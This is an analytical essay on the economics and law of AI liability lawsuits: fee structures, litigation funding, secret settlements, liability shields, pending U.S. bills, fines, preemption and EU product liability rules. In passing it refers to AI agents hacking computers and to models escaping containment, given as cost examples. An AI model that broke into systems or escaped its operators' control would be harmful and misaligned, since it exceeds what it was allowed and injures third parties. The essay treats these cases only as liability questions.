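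A lawyer and client can also agree at the start on a percentage that rises with the recovery. In an earlier example, a lawyer on a one-third fee preferred a $3 million settlement to a 60% chance of winning $10 million, because the trial would cost the lawyer another $1.2 million. Suppose the fee is instead 20% of the first $3 million and 40% of anything above that. Settling would earn the lawyer $600,000, while a trial would earn an expected $840,000 after costs, so the lawyer would prefer the trial. The client would pay 34% of a $10 million win, about the same as before. But lawyers would earn less from cases worth only $3 million and would turn more of them away.

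In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan combined a rising fee with an auction, in a price-fixing case against Christie's and Sotheby's. Each law firm bid an amount that the class would collect before the lawyers earned anything, and the winner would keep a quarter of anything it recovered above its bid. The winning firm bid $405 million, settled for $512 million and earned about $27 million. An ordinary 25% fee would have been $128 million.

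Bidders could estimate the value of that case because the government was already investigating. A firm bidding for an untested claim about AI would have to guess, and if it bid too high, it would have little reason to keep working. Auctions can also raise fees. In a suit over accounting fraud at Cendant, a judge used an auction to set a fee of $262 million, although the pension funds leading the case had negotiated a lower fee. An appeals court overturned the $262 million fee in 2001, and the lawyers eventually received $55 million.

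Hill proposes auctioning a share of the lawyer's future fee to investors before the case begins, which would set the fee and pay for the work. An investor could then keep a class from settling for too little. In Gilles and Friedman's example, lawyers accept $100 million to settle a case with a 75% chance of winning $1 billion. An investor could guarantee them and the class that $100 million, pay for the trial and take half of anything above it. The class and its lawyers would then expect $437.5 million, and the investor $312.5 million before trial costs. Rules against non-lawyers owning stakes in lawsuits are an obstacle. An investor would also have no more reason than the lawyer to care about a court order that makes a product safer.

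### Supervising the lawyer

Coffee points out in *Litigation Governance* (2010) that two of the best-known securities lawyers went to prison over secret payments to their plaintiffs. The 1995 rule that favours large investors as lead plaintiffs was supposed to produce more independent clients. Michael Perino found in 2012 that securities cases led by public pension funds settled for more and paid lawyers a smaller percentage. But Choi, Johnson-Skinner and Pritchard reported in *The Price of Pay to Play in Securities Class Actions* (2011) that state pension funds' advantage in fees disappeared when the analysis accounted for lawyers' campaign contributions to officials with influence over the funds.

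Other class actions have no such rule, and for most AI injuries there is no obvious institution to take charge of the lawsuit. A health insurer that had paid to treat hundreds of chatbot users might be able to take that role.

In a mass tort, each settlement is a private contract, so a judge often has no clear power to reject it. Judge Alvin Hellerstein still rejected a deal in March 2010, when more than 10,000 people who had worked at the World Trade Center site were about to settle for up to $657.5 million. Three months later they had a deal worth up to $712.5 million, and their lawyers had cut their fee from a third to a quarter. The defendants' maximum payment rose by 8%, but the workers' share of it, before expenses, rose by 22%, so rejecting the first deal did more for the clients than for deterrence. A less demanding judge might approve a poor deal to clear the docket. A federal rule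 on managing multidistrict litigation, in force since December 2025, doesn't give judges the power to approve settlements.

A judge has to know about a loan to tell whether it is pushing the lawyers to settle. The federal court in San Francisco requires the plaintiffs in proposed class actions to name anyone funding the case. But a defendant that saw the loan agreement could work out how fast the lawyers' debt was growing and make a low offer early, so it is safer to show the terms only to the judge.

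### Settlements that hide a danger

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 voids any settlement term that conceals a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. Journalists can challenge such a term in court. The Garcia case was in Florida, but there is no public sign that anyone has used the act against the Character.AI settlement. The act may not cover the settlement amount, which other families' lawyers would most like to know. A challenger also has to suspect a danger before seeing the documents that would prove it.

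Limits on sealed court files do less, because most secret settlements are private contracts that the parties never file. In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found sealed settlements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases.

Limits on secrecy also reduce what the first people to settle receive. Under a ban, the family in the earlier example would receive $2 million less, while later victims would benefit, as would users who learn of the danger from the published documents.

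### Protecting candid safety tests

A plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Without this rule, OpenAI might have hesitated to add parental controls after Adam Raine's death. Congress went further for hospitals in 2005 by making the error analyses they send to patient safety organisations confidential, though patients can still get their medical records. Schwartz found that hospitals became more open partly because of legal protection, which suggests that such laws can work.

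Whether this protection encourages safety work depends on which documents it covers. In an earlier example, a developer expected to pay $50 million a year, and $8 million of safety work raised this to $56 million because the tests produced damaging documents that plaintiffs could use in every remaining case. If plaintiffs couldn't use those new documents and cases still settled for an average of $500 million, the developer's expected payments would fall to $40 million, and the $10 million saved would more than cover the safety work. But if the law protected every internal warning, cases would settle for an average of only $300 million, and the same work would save the developer $6 million, less than it costs.

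A law for AI developers could follow the hospital model by protecting engineers' discussions of what went wrong, but not chat logs or test results. If the law protected those records too, a developer could hide almost anything by calling it a safety test.

### Shields for developers that meet a standard

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as an incentive that lawmakers could offer in return for audits and disclosure. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, takes this approach. It would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, testing and risks, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would have 30 days to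 update these after discovering an important new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness.

Cynthia Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill would not affect the chatbot death cases, because no professional stood between the user and the chatbot. Because it rewards disclosure rather than safety, a developer could accurately describe a serious flaw, leave it in place and keep its immunity, unless a court called that reckless. Doctors would bear more of the risk and might demand safer models, much as doctors who feared lawsuits seem to have bought safer equipment.

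Some state bills have offered broader protection. California's 2025 bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence to injury claims if a private body had certified their models. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. The frontier law that Illinois enacted in July, SB 315, requires audits instead.

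A liability shield can keep victims from recovering damages, as Michigan's did. From 1996 the state barred most injury suits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Vioxx had that approval, so Michigan patients generally couldn't sue its maker, Merck. The state repealed the law in 2023.

A shield also appeals only to developers that expect to pay for harm without one. In the worm example, a developer with poor containment expects to pay $400,000 a year when r, the share of harm paid, is 0.2, so it would not spend $600,000 on better containment to earn immunity. When r is 0.4, it would, because immunity would save it $800,000. But if a $50,000 report were enough to earn immunity, the developer would buy the report at either value of r and have no financial reason to contain the worm.

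Whether an audit is worth more than a report depends on who pays for it. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, and thinks only the risk of a lawsuit would discourage developers from hiring auditors who approve without scrutiny. A law that made the audit a defence would remove that risk.

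In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, but a law could still require that AI auditors be paid from a central fund.

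### Bills that would make suing easier

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would remove several obstacles that lawyers now face. It would classify every AI system as a product and create a federal right to sue its developer for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or a dangerous defect. Plaintiffs could recover for purely financial or reputational losses. In most design cases they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Meeting safety regulations would help a developer's case but would not decide it.

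The bill would also void terms of use that waive rights or rule out a court or procedure, which should cover class action waivers. If that raised the chance of success in the two million users' case from 5% to 50%, their lawyer would go from an expected loss of $1.75 million to an expected profit of $9.5 million.

Plaintiffs could ask for court orders and lawyers' fees as well as damages, so a lawyer might earn a fee for getting a developer to make a product safer. Federal fee rules have two gaps that could weaken this incentive. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), the Supreme Court let a defendant offer the changes the plaintiffs wanted on condition that their lawyers gave up their fee. In *Buckhannon* (2001), it denied fees under two civil rights statutes to plaintiffs whose opponent had changed its conduct without a court order. A developer could use the same tactics unless the bill ruled them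 out.

The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings about teenagers' deaths rely on cases in which no court had decided who was liable. Congress also can't settle the First Amendment question by stating in the bill that it regulates products without affecting expressive speech. The bill still requires an injury, so it would not cover near misses.

Two proposals from autumn 2026 concern AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would help settle who is responsible when an agent breaks into a computer, a question the Ninth Circuit left open. The CLAIM Act, a draft by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties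 to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company in Hugging Face's position could benefit from either proposal.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's introduction, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action and no co-sponsors. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

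### State laws, fines and outside monitors

The new state laws on frontier AI do little for private plaintiffs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave fines to state officials, and there is no sign that the similar Illinois law lets victims sue. SB 53 does let employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

Other state laws help injured people more. Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots has let anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees. Another California law stops developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models, but it didn't pass that year.

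Fines can cover near misses, but American fines are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. If nine harmless escapes happened for every damaging one, a $1 million fine for each escape would bring the yearly savings from better containment to $300,000, half of what the containment costs. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. Fines that large might tempt a developer to hide an escape, so the fine for a promptly reported escape would need to be much smaller.

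A court order with an outside monitor can require a specific precaution, but its effect depends on how well the monitor does the job. Under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme every two years. PwC judged the controls effective for a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Meta's 2026 settlement gives the states a say in choosing the auditor, which should help.

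### What federal law might take away

Congress could also override (pre-empt) state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to pursue a single national standard, but WLF (2026), a pro-business legal group, expects this to require bipartisan compromise.

The main attempt at federal preemption is the FRONTIER Act, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would replace state rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports with federal ones. According to PolicyRisk, states could still protect minors and enforce general laws that don't target developers. Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive, but a state law that made only AI developers strictly liable might not.

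The act would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day (Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

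Senators were meanwhile discussing a federal duty of care. Under that plan, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. A federal official could check a developer's care before anyone got hurt, which a jury can't do, but the official might choose not to.

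Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative to the FRONTIER Act, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also allow evaluators to certify themselves.

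*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Hashim and Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could limit the orders available in cases like California's suit over the Hugging Face hack. The article does not report a ban on ordinary damages suits. After the criticism, Anthropic said its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

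### The European approach

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover software, including AI systems, so plaintiffs there won't have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product. Developers will be strictly liable for defects that cause death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data. They can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

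An injured person with a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a plaintiff can also obtain a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. These rules make withholding records riskier, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose.

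Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company could not claim if an AI agent hacked its computers, and nobody can claim for a near miss. Developers can also normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

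European countries mostly make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. The table applies that rule to the death case from earlier, with a $10 million recovery, a 35% fee and $1 million in costs. It assumes that the developer spends $2 million on its defence, and that the plaintiff's lawyer pays that amount if the plaintiff loses and recovers the $1 million if the plaintiff wins.

| Chance of winning | Lawyer's expected profit if each side pays its own costs | If the loser pays |
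|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.8m | $2.2m |
| 50% | $0.75m | $0.25m |
| 30% | $0.05m | −$1.05m |

If the loser must pay the winner's legal fees, strong cases become more attractive and doubtful ones less so. This discourages baseless suits, but also suits over new kinds of AI harm, where nobody knows how a court will rule. Florida had this rule for medical malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995) found that plaintiffs dropped more of their claims, while those who continued won more often and received larger settlements. Doctors turned against the rule partly because patients who lost often couldn't pay.

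The EU lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue for groups of people. These bodies can seek court orders as well as compensation, and they don't need a fee to justify a case. Coffee suggests that an organisation like this, whose reputation would depend on serving the class well, could take the place of a lawyer who risks money on winning. It would still need funds. Tech Justice Law, the nearest American equivalent in the chatbot cases, has worked alongside commercial firms.

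Europe's approach can also leave most victims out, because many countries limit group suits to people who sign up, and few people sign up over small losses. When the British consumer group Which? sued over price-fixed football shirts in 2007, only about 130 people joined, although hundreds of thousands had bought the shirts. Britain later allowed some competition suits to include everyone who didn't opt out. One of these, against Mastercard, began as a £14 billion claim and settled in 2025 for £200 million, over the objections of the investor that had funded the suit.
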